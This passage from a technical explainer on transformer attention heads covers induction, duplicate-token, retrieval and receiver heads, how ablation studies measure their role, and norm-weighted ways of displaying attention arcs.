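Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing kind of experiment on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured in-context learning differently, as task accuracy given a few examples in the prompt. They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with that head's average output over other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

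In one task, the model has to answer "Foo" if a sequence of four letters repeats a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it doesn't. Guessing gets half the answers right. With ten examples in the prompt, these were the accuracies in percent:

| Change to the model | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Ablate the top 1% of heads | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Ablate a random 1% | 85.9 | 86.9 |
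| Ablate the top 3% | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Ablate a random 3% | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Block only the induction arcs of the top 3% | 58.7 | 61.2 |

In Llama, 1% is about ten heads out of 1,024, and removing them cost most of what the model had gained from the examples.

The last row is the most relevant to reading arcs. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each label, colon and line break from attending to the tokens that had followed earlier ones of the same kind. Blocking these arcs did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in Llama, and more in InternLM. Blocking may do more damage because a head with a blocked arc must attend to other tokens and may write something misleading, while an ablated head contributes only a harmless average. In either case, the arcs carry much of what these heads contribute to the task.

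An example from Llama's highest-scoring head shows how these arcs can support a task other than literal copying. In a task with pairs of words, the colon before the missing answer attended mainly to earlier labels, especially the correct one, "Foo". Every earlier colon was followed by a label, so literal induction would attend to all the labels equally. Favoring the correct label requires comparing what came before each colon.

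Results on ordinary language tasks varied more. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improved when a model was given ten examples instead of none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, ablating the top 1% of Llama's heads removed 63.8% of this improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. On a hate-speech task, the targeted ablation was not clearly more damaging than the random one. They note that a high matching score is only a proxy for an induction head, and that their experiments can't rule out other mechanisms that contribute to learning from examples.

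### Choosing between earlier continuations

In ordinary text, the same token is often followed by different tokens. After "San Antonio" and "San Francisco", a third "San" has two candidate continuations, "Antonio" and "Francisco", and an induction head that matches only one token can't distinguish between them.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found heads that do choose between possible next tokens. Their example text describes a traveller who visited San Antonio and San Francisco and saw the Alamo in San Antonio. It ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in layer 2 attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio". The result held on average over 32 such prompts.

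The researchers studied the difference more closely with random tokens. They arranged a few tokens into several fixed orders, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, and shuffled many copies of these blocks into one long text. The token after c is then a in one block and b in another, and only the preceding tokens show which is right. Over the course of the text, some induction heads learned to attend to the continuation from the right kind of block. These adaptive heads were in later layers, while those in earlier layers attended to all continuations. When they ablated all induction heads, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

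Part of the longer context seems to come through a previous-token head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Saanum and colleagues ablated head 4 of layer 13, which attends one token back, and examined an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for the correct block. The previous-token head can pass on longer context because the residual stream at the previous position already contains information that earlier heads collected from further back. In a drawing, both heads have the usual arcs of their types, and the one-token arcs don't show that the previous-token head carries context from several tokens.

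A text with a single repeated block can't distinguish adaptive heads from simple ones, because each token has only one continuation. A useful second test is a text where the same token has two different continuations, with enough context to decide between them.

### Matches between different tokens

Some heads match similar tokens instead of identical ones. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose strongest attention in a poem goes from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This isn't literal induction, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The arc makes sense once the reader looks at the word before the attended token, "dream", which rhymes with "gleam".

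They broke the attention score down into pairs of features. In literal induction, the most important pair would be "the current token is X" at the query and "the token after X" at the key. Here the match was inexact, pairing a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit still worked as it does in literal induction, reading a line break at the attended position and raising the prediction of another.

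The induction score in HeadVis can't detect such a match because it averages a head's weights only over pairs in which the token before the attended one is identical to the query token. Since "dream" and "gleam" are different tokens, the arc adds nothing to the score, however thick it is. Luger and colleagues found that early-layer induction heads often copy literally, while heads in the middle layers match more loosely. They list heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle". A low score therefore doesn't rule out induction, particularly in the middle layers. For each thick arc, a reader can compare the query token with the token just before the attended one to see whether they are related.

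A high score doesn't prove that a head only copies literally, either. The three heads that Olsson and colleagues scored for both properties all match prefixes on random tokens, but two of them also do more than literal copying. One is a translation head. When it processes an English sentence followed by its French and German versions, it attends to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. The stripe in the heat map isn't straight, because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. The third head processes lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the label depends on whether the line starts with a month or a colour and ends with an animal or a fruit. It gives about 65% of its attention from the colons to positions in earlier lines of the right category.

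A head can also copy more than the next token, for instance all of "cardinals", which splits into "card" and "inals". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. To find these heads, they insert a head's output from one text into the model's run on another. If this raises the probability of the next token, the head does some kind of copying. If it also raises the probability of the token after that, they infer that the head carries the whole word. The test depends on the head's output, so arcs alone can't replace it.

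Ablations in Llama-2-7B showed that the two groups have different functions. Without the token induction heads, the model quickly lost the ability to copy nonsense but did better on tasks that depend on meaning. Removing the concept induction heads made it fail at translation, synonyms and opposites, though it could still copy nonsense. The model could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either group of heads can do this. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased text it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a repeated Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

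The division may help explain a challenge to the importance of induction heads. According to Feucht and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Yin and Steinhardt compares token induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate, and finds that function-vector heads matter more for in-context learning. Feucht and colleagues suggest that verbatim copying is less useful for in-context learning than copying concepts or identifying the task. This doesn't contradict the ablations by Crosbie and Shutova, who compared induction heads with random heads, not function-vector heads. Their results show that the heads with the best induction arcs contribute to learning from examples, but not that they contribute the most.

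### Heads that attend to repeated tokens

Duplicate-token heads look most like induction heads, because their arcs also appear only where something repeats and end one token away from where an induction head's arcs end. Wang and colleagues identified them in 2022 in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict which person in a sentence receives something. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) studies these heads more closely in the same model. It is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it describes what the heads do on test texts without analyzing their weights.

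Balogh tested the heads on pairs of sentences, such as one that mentions "the doctor" twice and one that mentions it once. In four of the model's 144 heads, a repeated token attended far more to its earlier copy than other tokens did to a random earlier position. He compared these heads to Bloom filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a member, but it gives more false positives as the set grows.

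In the experiment that tested this comparison, a false alarm was a new token that still gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the earlier text. His first version used longer texts to fit in more distinct tokens, and the false alarms of layer 3, head 0 rose much as the theory predicts. But a longer text changes the positions and the number of tokens that compete in the softmax, whatever the tokens are. He repeated the test with every text 200 tokens long and padding in the unused places:

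| Head | Weight on earlier copy | Weight on random earlier token | False alarms, 5 distinct tokens | False alarms, 180 distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Layer 1, head 11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 62.7% | 100% |
| Layer 3, head 0 | 0.277 | 0.005 | 100% | 100% |

Layer 3, head 0 now raised a false alarm for every new token at every setting, as did ordinary heads Balogh tested for comparison. He reclassified the layer 3 head as one that attends broadly to all earlier text. But that label doesn't fit the first two columns, because a head that treated all earlier tokens alike would not give a repeated word's earlier copy 0.277 and a random token 0.005. The results fit better with a head that attends to an earlier copy if there is one and to the earlier text in general if there isn't. The controlled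 test still showed that the rising curve came from the length of the texts.

The other three heads rank first, second and fourth in the model on a test for duplicate-token heads, so they aren't a new type. Their weights of just under one half would fit a head that matches identical tokens, since the current token matches itself as well as its earlier copy. Only layer 1, head 11 follows the curve predicted by the Bloom filter comparison, and even a perfect fit is little evidence for it, because Balogh fitted two parameters to five data points, three of them at 100%.

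None of the three is among the 16 induction heads or the 11 previous-token heads that he identified with standard tests. The layers where each type of head appears also fit the mechanisms. The duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 and 1, where the embeddings alone are enough for a match. The previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 6 and the induction heads in layers 5 to 11, so most induction heads have previous-token heads in earlier layers.

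An arc from one of these heads doesn't always mark an exact repeat. When Balogh replaced the second "doctor" with a synonym, layer 1, head 11 still gave the first "doctor" 29% of the attention it gave when the word was repeated, compared with 1% for layer 0, head 5. The heads' outputs also affect the model's predictions when no word repeats. Replacing the outputs of all four original candidates with their averages raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one.

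## Recognizing long-range heads

A long-range head puts much of its attention on tokens far back in the text, not counting attention sinks. An induction head has long arcs when the earlier copy of a token is thousands of tokens away. Other heads attend from a question to a distant passage that answers it. Models rely on these heads to look up facts in long documents, but their arcs are hard to find in a drawing because the two ends rarely fit on one screen.

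### Measuring distance

The average distance of a head's attention can be misleading. If a query gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to a token 1,000 places back, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 tokens, although neither arc is anywhere near that long. It is more informative to choose a distance $D$ and add up the weight beyond it:

$$F_D = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\ \sum_{j < i-D} a_{ij}$$

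Here $Q$ is the set of query positions that have at least one token more than $D$ places back. These are the values for a single query with three different patterns:

| Attention pattern | Average distance | Share beyond 64 tokens | Largest weight beyond 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 one back, 0.1 a thousand back | 100.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All on the token 101 back | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even over 2,000 tokens | 999.5 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |

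The last row gives the chance level, which is the far share under uniform attention. For the last token of a 2,000-token text, this is about 97%, because 1,935 of the 2,000 keys are more than 64 places back. Averaged over all 2,000 queries, it is 86%, because early tokens have few distant tokens to attend to. A head with a far share of 0.9 may therefore not favor any particular distant token. The largest single weight beyond $D$ distinguishes such a head from one that focuses on a particular place.

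Arcs to the first token also count as long, so the calculation should leave them out. With an attention pattern `A` from the earlier code:

```python
def far_share(A, D=64):
    far = A.tril(-D - 1)[:, 1:]     # leaves out the first token
    return far[D + 2:].sum(1).mean()
```

Researchers need to state the distance when they report long-range attention. Oskin counts a token as far if it is 65 or more places back when he analyzes 2,048-token stretches of novels, but in other experiments he plants passages 32,000 or 128,000 tokens before the question.

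### Layers with a sliding window

Some models restrict certain layers to a sliding window. In those layers, the mask removes every key more than a fixed number of tokens back, so the weights on those keys are exactly 0 and no head can have a longer arc. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, therefore searched for long-range heads only in the layers of Google's Gemma-4-E4B that attend to the whole text. A far share of 0 in a windowed layer isn't evidence of what the head has learned. Information can still travel farther in several steps, since a head in a later layer can pick up what an earlier head copied partway.

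Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, restricted 85% of the heads in two Qwen3 models to the last 8,192 tokens and the first four. These heads can still have very long arcs, but only to the first four tokens, which serve as sinks. The other 15% attended to the whole text while the model read the prompt. While it generated an answer, they attended only to a selection of tokens, from anywhere in the text, estimated to hold 90% of the weight. After a few hundred training steps, the models performed nearly as well as before on long texts. Most heads evidently don't need arcs longer than 8,192 tokens, at least after some training.

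### Displaying thousands of tokens

One way to draw fewer arcs is to group them by sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems. The model's answers averaged about 4,200 tokens in 144 sentences. A text of that length has 8.9 million token arcs per head but only about 10,400 sentence arcs.

An arc between two sentences can show the average attention weight over all pairs of their tokens, but averaging can hide a strong arc between individual tokens. If a query gives 0.6 of its attention to one word of a 30-token sentence and nothing to the others, the average for that query is 0.02. Summing the weights over the attended sentence keeps the 0.6 visible but favors long sentences, because a diffuse head gives more total weight to a sentence with more tokens. To correct for this, the display can also show how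 much weight each sentence would get from uniform attention.

A second way is to draw only the strongest few arcs per query, but this can hide most of a head's attention. Zhou and colleagues found that in one long passage, a retrieval head's attention from "Galápagos" spread over so many related words that it took about 8,000 tokens to cover 90% of the weight. When the model had to look up a single planted fact, two tokens covered 96.6%. Five arcs per query would show almost all the attention in the lookup but almost none of the attention from "Galápagos". Printing the visible share of attention beside each query would reveal the difference.

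The third way is to show one query at a time, for instance by coloring the whole document by the weights from one selected token. This keeps all the weights, but the reader has to choose the right token. Choosing only the position where the model starts its answer, the obvious choice, may not be enough, and an experiment by Oskin shows why. He planted a passage containing a code word and a seven-digit number, along with three passages of the same form, and asked for the number that went with the code word. Then he used the attention mask to hide the passage from part of the question.

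Mistral-7B gave the right number in 75 of 81 documents when the token before the code word and all later tokens could attend to the passage. When only tokens after the code word could attend to it, the model never gave the right number. In a smaller test with eight documents, the model still got three or four answers right when only the tokens just before the number could attend to the passage. The arcs from the question's key word are therefore worth checking as well as those from the answer.

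### The planted-sentence test

Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They used a common test called needle in a haystack, in which researchers plant a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. One planted sentence said the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The model couldn't know the expected answer without finding that sentence.

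A head gets credit for an answer token if its strongest arc ends at a token in the planted sentence and the model writes that same token next. The retrieval score is

$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the planted sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied by this rule. Here is an invented example with six tokens:

| Token the model writes | Where the head's strongest arc ends | Credit |
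|---|---|---|
| eat | First token of the text | No |
| a | "a" in the planted sentence | Yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the planted sentence | Yes |
| in | "in" in the planted sentence | Yes |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the planted sentence | Yes |
| Park | "sandwich" in the planted sentence | No |

The score is 4/6, or 0.67. It ignores the thickness of the arcs, so a weight of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.95 if it is the head's largest.

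An ordinary induction head can also do well on this test. Once the model has written the first token of the planted sentence, each later token follows an exact match. An ideal induction head would therefore score 0.9 on a ten-token sentence that the model repeats word for word, missing only the first token. The arc at the start of the answer best shows whether a head can find the sentence without a match to copy from.

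Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the study's threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored 0. Head scores correlated above 0.8 between versions of the same base model, even after further training for chat or longer texts. A list of retrieval heads can therefore be reused for a model's chat version, but an unrelated model needs a new list.

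They then ablated the highest-scoring heads. Removing 50 of them, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50 out of 100, while removing random heads did much less damage. The model left out parts of the planted sentence when only the strongest heads were removed, and wrote fluent but invented answers when more were removed. When the intact model invented an answer, its retrieval heads were attending mainly to the first token. The arcs can thus help explain a wrong answer by showing whether a head attended to the first token, and so retrieved nothing, or attended to the wrong passage.

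### Scoring heads by the question

The 2024 score finds heads that copy exact words. It can miss a head that finds the right passage when the model answers in other words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score the arcs that start in the question instead:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in d} a_{ij}$$

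Here $q$ is the set of token positions in the question and $d$ is the set of token positions in the passage that answers it. Computing the score requires a label for the right passage but no generated answer. Zhang and colleagues used 70 examples from a dataset of questions about long chat histories.

This changed the list considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Two random lists of that length would share about one head, so the scores are related. Removing the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the planted-sentence test almost completely. Removing the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though researchers had used that test to choose them. A head that finds the passage may be harder to replace than one of several that copy from it.

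To rank passages, Zhang and colleagues also subtract the attention each passage gets when "N/A" replaces the question. A display could do the same. An arc that stays just as thick after this replacement probably reflects the passage's position or form.

The thickness of these arcs also depends on text length. Suppose a head's scaled score for the right token is 8 points above its score for every other token. With 2,000 other tokens, the right one gets a weight of 0.60. With 32,000 it gets 0.09, and with 128,000 only 0.02, although it still ranks first.

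In *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of connections, finding the next one at each step. As the list grew, its accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5% on most steps, but their attention weight on it fell sharply. A fixed weight threshold would remove these arcs from a drawing of a long text, so a display should rank passages as well as show their weights.

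The lost attention weight appears to affect the model's performance. Ye and colleagues used the query-focused heads to choose important tokens, then raised those tokens' scores in all heads. This improved results on two long-text benchmarks by up to 25% relative to a standard method for extending a model's usable text length.

### Different heads at different steps

Both scores average over many tokens, which hides how much a head's behavior changes during one answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying rule separately to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads satisfied the rule at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads satisfied it at least once.

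To measure how much the active heads overlapped with a fixed list, they divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.35 for the top 20 retrieval heads and 0.12 for the top 100. They concluded that even a longer fixed list would leave out most of the heads in use, but the list of 100 appears to have included nearly all of them. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the measure could not exceed about 0.13 even if every active head were on the list, so a value of 0.12 means that roughly 95% of them were. About two thirds were already in the top 20. The active heads do change from step to step, but mostly within a fixed pool.

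Lin and colleagues also ablated whichever heads met the rule at each step. This did far more damage than removing the same number of heads from the top of the fixed list, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0 when they removed up to 20 active heads per step. Part of the difference arises because they chose heads that were attending to the token the model was about to write, so the ablation removed heads supporting that token. When reading arcs, it helps to look at several answer tokens before deciding whether a head retrieves.

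### Retrieval heads across languages and layers

In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Patel, Trivedi and colleagues ran the planted-sentence test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.6% of the heads that qualified in at least one language qualified in all five. The figure was 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5, a smaller Microsoft model. Their threshold was 0.01, a tenth of the one Wu and colleagues used, so between 18% and 26% of each model's heads counted as retrieval heads. A stricter threshold might change the shared fraction.

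Patel and colleagues also planted a sentence in one language and had the model answer in another. A head got credit if its strongest arc ended at the word whose translation the model was writing. They call heads that do this retrieval-transition heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads in English, German or Swahili were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads.

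Removing 25 transition heads lowered that model's average accuracy on a set of reasoning questions from 36.6% to 17.9%, even though the questions and answers were in the same language. Removing 25 retrieval heads lowered it to 28.8%, and removing random heads had almost no effect. Most of the difference between removing transition heads and removing retrieval heads came from German and Afrikaans. In English and Chinese, both lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

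Where a model's long-range heads are depends on how researchers look for them:

| What the search rewards | Model | Location of the top heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying exact words | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | 18 of the top 50 in the last 3 layers |
| Finding a word to translate | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | Mainly layers 14–23 |
| Attending from a question to the right passage | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Layers 17–20 |
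| Attending to all planted records before an answer | Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | Mainly layers 22–29 |

The heads that copy exact words are concentrated in a few late layers, while heads that find relevant passages are often in the middle layers. This is consistent with middle layers locating the information and late layers then turning it into output, but the table cannot establish that order because it compares different models.

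Models also differ in how much they depend on a few heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their own answers over those of a copy with its retrieval heads removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, where a few heads have most of the high retrieval scores, this training raised the result on a long-text benchmark from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Removing random heads from the copy instead raised it to only 47.0. In Qwen3-8B, where retrieval scores are less concentrated, removing random heads worked slightly better at that length, with a result of 45.9 against 45.6. A short list of "the retrieval heads" may therefore describe Llama better than Qwen.

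### Reading distant text by word and by description

Oskin's November 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, examines what long-range heads match. He looked for heads in Mistral-7B whose attention to an earlier occurrence of the current token helped predict the next token. He selected 16 of these reader heads using half of a set of novels, then repeated the selection on the other half. Thirteen heads were selected both times, all in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32.

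These heads seem to choose between earlier occurrences of a token using more than each occurrence's distance or the exact words before it. For example, they continued "said the" by attending to "said my convict to the", hundreds of tokens earlier, where the next word was "sergeant". Oskin compared the heads with a rule that picked the occurrence preceded by the longest sequence of tokens identical to the current text. In about 80% of the cases where the heads were right and the rule was wrong, the occurrence they picked had no preceding token in common with the current text. He did not ablate the heads, so this shows what their attention predicts but not how much the model depends on it.

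Such a match depends little on distance and relies mostly on the slow pairs in rotary encoding. In one 8,000-token document, the 15 slowest of Mistral's 64 pairs accounted for 59% of the score between queries and distant keys. Oskin also changed the positions encoded in distant keys without changing the text. Mistral-7B still found all 7,500 planted numbers across 25 kinds of change within its trained length. A positional head, by contrast, depends on the encoded positions that he changed.

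The match did depend on the wording of the question. Oskin asked for planted numbers either by their code word or by a description with no content word in common with the passage, much as one might ask about "the pet" when the text mentions a cat. Three similar passages served as decoys. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Distance and type of question | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
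|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, description | 95.1 | 88.9 | 98.8 |
| 3,000 tokens, description | 71.6 | 60.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 tokens, description | 63.0 | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| 20,000 tokens, description | not reported | 17.3 | 75.3 |
| Far end, description | 7.4 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Far end, code word | 88.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

The far end is 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. The description prompts included a worked example. Without it, the far-end figures were 11.1% for Mistral and 16.0% for the smaller Llama, so the full range there was 0 to 16%.

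Most of these figures come from 81 or 82 documents, but the smaller Llama's result for code words comes from only 16. For that result, the surrounding text also changed between the nearer and farther tests, so distance may not explain the whole decline. That problem doesn't affect Mistral or the larger Llama.

Moving the passage closer did not solve the problem. With the passage's keys just beyond the last 8,192 tokens, Mistral answered 24 of 25 questions that used the code word but only 1 of 25 that used a description. When the model first wrote down the name of the described thing, correct answers rose from 9 to 56 out of 81 in Mistral, and from 13 to 61 in the smaller Llama. Once the name was in the recent text, the model could match it to the same word far back.

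These results measure the model's answers, so a head may still attend to related words at a distance, as the "Galápagos" example shows. But faint arcs spread across related passages are weak evidence that the model can use those passages. Arcs may be faint even when a lookup succeeds. In 16 documents of 128,000 tokens, the average weight on distant keys was highest in layer 15, at 0.235.

### Attention across written reasoning

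Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so long arcs can run back to the question or to the model's own earlier sentences. Wu and colleagues found that removing retrieval heads from Mistral-7B made it less accurate when it reasoned in writing but had little effect when it answered directly. Without those heads, its written reasoning left out information from the question and used made-up details instead.

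Shan and colleagues studied this with a counting task. They scattered up to 20 records through a long text and asked how many there were. Without written reasoning, some heads in Qwen3-8B attended to many records at once from the position just before the answer. With reasoning, the model listed the records, and some heads attended to the next record just before the model wrote it down. In a simplified heat map, the two patterns look like this:

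```
                          record 1   record 2   record 3
direct answer
  before the count           +          +          +

written reasoning
  before item 1              #          .          .
  before item 2              .          #          .
  before item 3              .          .          #
```

Shan and colleagues found heads with the broad pattern by multiplying the total attention weight on the records by the share of records it effectively covered. Removing the top 32 of these heads at the position before the count changed Qwen's direct answers by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma, removing six heads had an effect of 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random ones. The broad fan of arcs therefore contributes to the count, but not reliably. In texts of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers across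 12 groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 0% with twenty. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over text lengths and numbers of records.

Bogdan and colleagues looked for heads that attend from many later sentences to the same few earlier ones, and called them receiver heads. They examined 20 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, and ignored attention between sentences fewer than four apart. In a sentence-by-sentence heat map, a receiver head has a few dark columns. These usually belong to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check a result, while sentences that carry out a calculation get little attention. Such a column can look like an attention sink, so the reader has to check whether the attention depends on the sentence's content.

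Removing receiver heads had a modest effect. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems, and removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no clear difference. Accuracy fell to 48.8% when 256 receiver heads were removed, and to 52.7% when other heads from the same layers were removed instead. The gap became significant only at 512 heads, with 27.7% against 37.3%. That is over a quarter of the model's heads, so the result doesn't identify a small group that its reasoning depends on. Bogdan and colleagues also note that a sentence's position in the solution influences how much attention it gets.

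They tested each sentence by blocking all attention to it, in every head, and measuring how the predictions for later sentences changed. For comparison, they had the model rewrite the solution from that sentence onwards and kept the versions where the new sentence had a different meaning. The two measures of influence agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. A dark column is therefore a reason to test a sentence, but a poor estimate of its effect on the rest of the solution.

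Selecting heads by their effect instead of their attention can give a larger difference between removing the selected heads and removing random ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) chose heads by inserting their activations from one run of a model into another. Removing the chosen heads reduced accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6% to 0%, while removing random ones reduced it to 37.5%. The same heads also contributed to direct answers and arithmetic, so they aren't specific to written reasoning, and selecting them this way doesn't show what their arcs look like.

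## What passes along an arc

Positional, induction and long-range heads differ in where their arcs end. An arc's thickness doesn't reflect the OV circuit, so researchers have developed other measures of how much a head copies from each token.

### Weight times length

A head's output is the weighted sum of the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ that its OV circuit produces:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_{OV}$$

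The size of one token's contribution is therefore its attention weight times the length of its transformed vector. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.) For example, if "keys" gives "her" a weight of 0.9 and "Anna" a weight of 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths 1 and 20, then "her" contributes 0.9 and "Anna" contributes 2.0. "Anna" contributes more than twice as much as "her", even though the arc to "her" is nine times as thick.

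Contributions can also cancel. In this invented example, the transformed vectors have only two numbers each:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | (5, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
| lost | 0.4 | (−5, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2.0 |
| her | 0.2 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The contributions from "Anna" and "lost" add up to zero, so the head's output, (0, 0.6), comes entirely from "her". A drawing of the weights would show thick arcs for "Anna" and "lost" and a thin one for "her".

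Complete cancellation is probably rare between ordinary tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues compared the directions of value vectors within each head, excluding the attention sink. In Llama and Mistral models the vectors were nearly at right angles, with a median cosine of about 0.1. In Gemma they pointed somewhat the same way, with a median of about 0.4. Contributions at right angles still give an output shorter than the sum of their lengths. For example, two contributions of length 2 give an output of length 2.8, not 4.

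### Displays weighted by length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing each attention weight with the length, or norm, of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. The paper calls this norm-based analysis. All the arcs that end at a token share its transformed vector, $f(x_j)$, so a display needs only one extra number per token, the length of that vector. Multiplying each column of the attention pattern by its token's number gives the new table. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses a table of this form to look for made-up passages in generated text.

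For the GPT-2 head in the earlier code, the calculation takes a few lines:

```python
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True,
            output_hidden_states=True)
A = out.attentions[5][0, 1]
block, h = model.transformer.h[5], 1
x = block.ln_1(out.hidden_states[5][0])      # normalized stream
v = block.attn.c_attn(x)[:, 1536 + 64*h : 1536 + 64*(h+1)]
f = v @ block.attn.c_proj.weight[64*h : 64*(h+1)]
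N = A * f.norm(dim=-1)                       # norm-weighted arcs
```

The rows of `N` no longer add up to 1. A row of small numbers means the head wrote little at that position, so arcs from different heads can be compared in a way that attention weights can't.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT, using 992 stretches of Wikipedia text. Commas, full stops and the markers that BERT adds to every text received a large share of the attention weight, but their contributions were small. For the separator, a marker that follows each passage, the rank correlation between attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

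Common words also had short transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. Without the markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. So BERT limits what it copies from words like "the" mainly through the length of their vectors, which an arc doesn't show.

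Norm weighting changes most other arcs less than these results suggest. Within a head in BERT, the transformed vectors' lengths typically differed from their average by about 22%. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in newer models too, the value vectors of ordinary tokens have nearly the same length within a head. Norm weighting therefore removes thick arcs to sinks and markers but mostly preserves the order of the remaining arcs in a row.

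Translation offers a way to check the corrected arcs, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models and matched each English word to the German word with the thickest arc. They report an alignment error rate, where lower is better, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, average layer | 68.5 |
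| Norm-weighted, average layer | 60.4 |
| Attention weights, best layer | 29.8 |
| Norm-weighted, best layer | 25.0 |
| fast_align, a dedicated alignment program | 28.4 |
| GIZA++, another such program | 21.0 |

These figures come from matching the German words to the English word the model has just read. The layer with the largest contributions was the best one for this. When the researchers instead matched the German words to the English word the model was about to write, that layer had an error rate of 83.0. A large contribution doesn't indicate which of the two English words it concerns.

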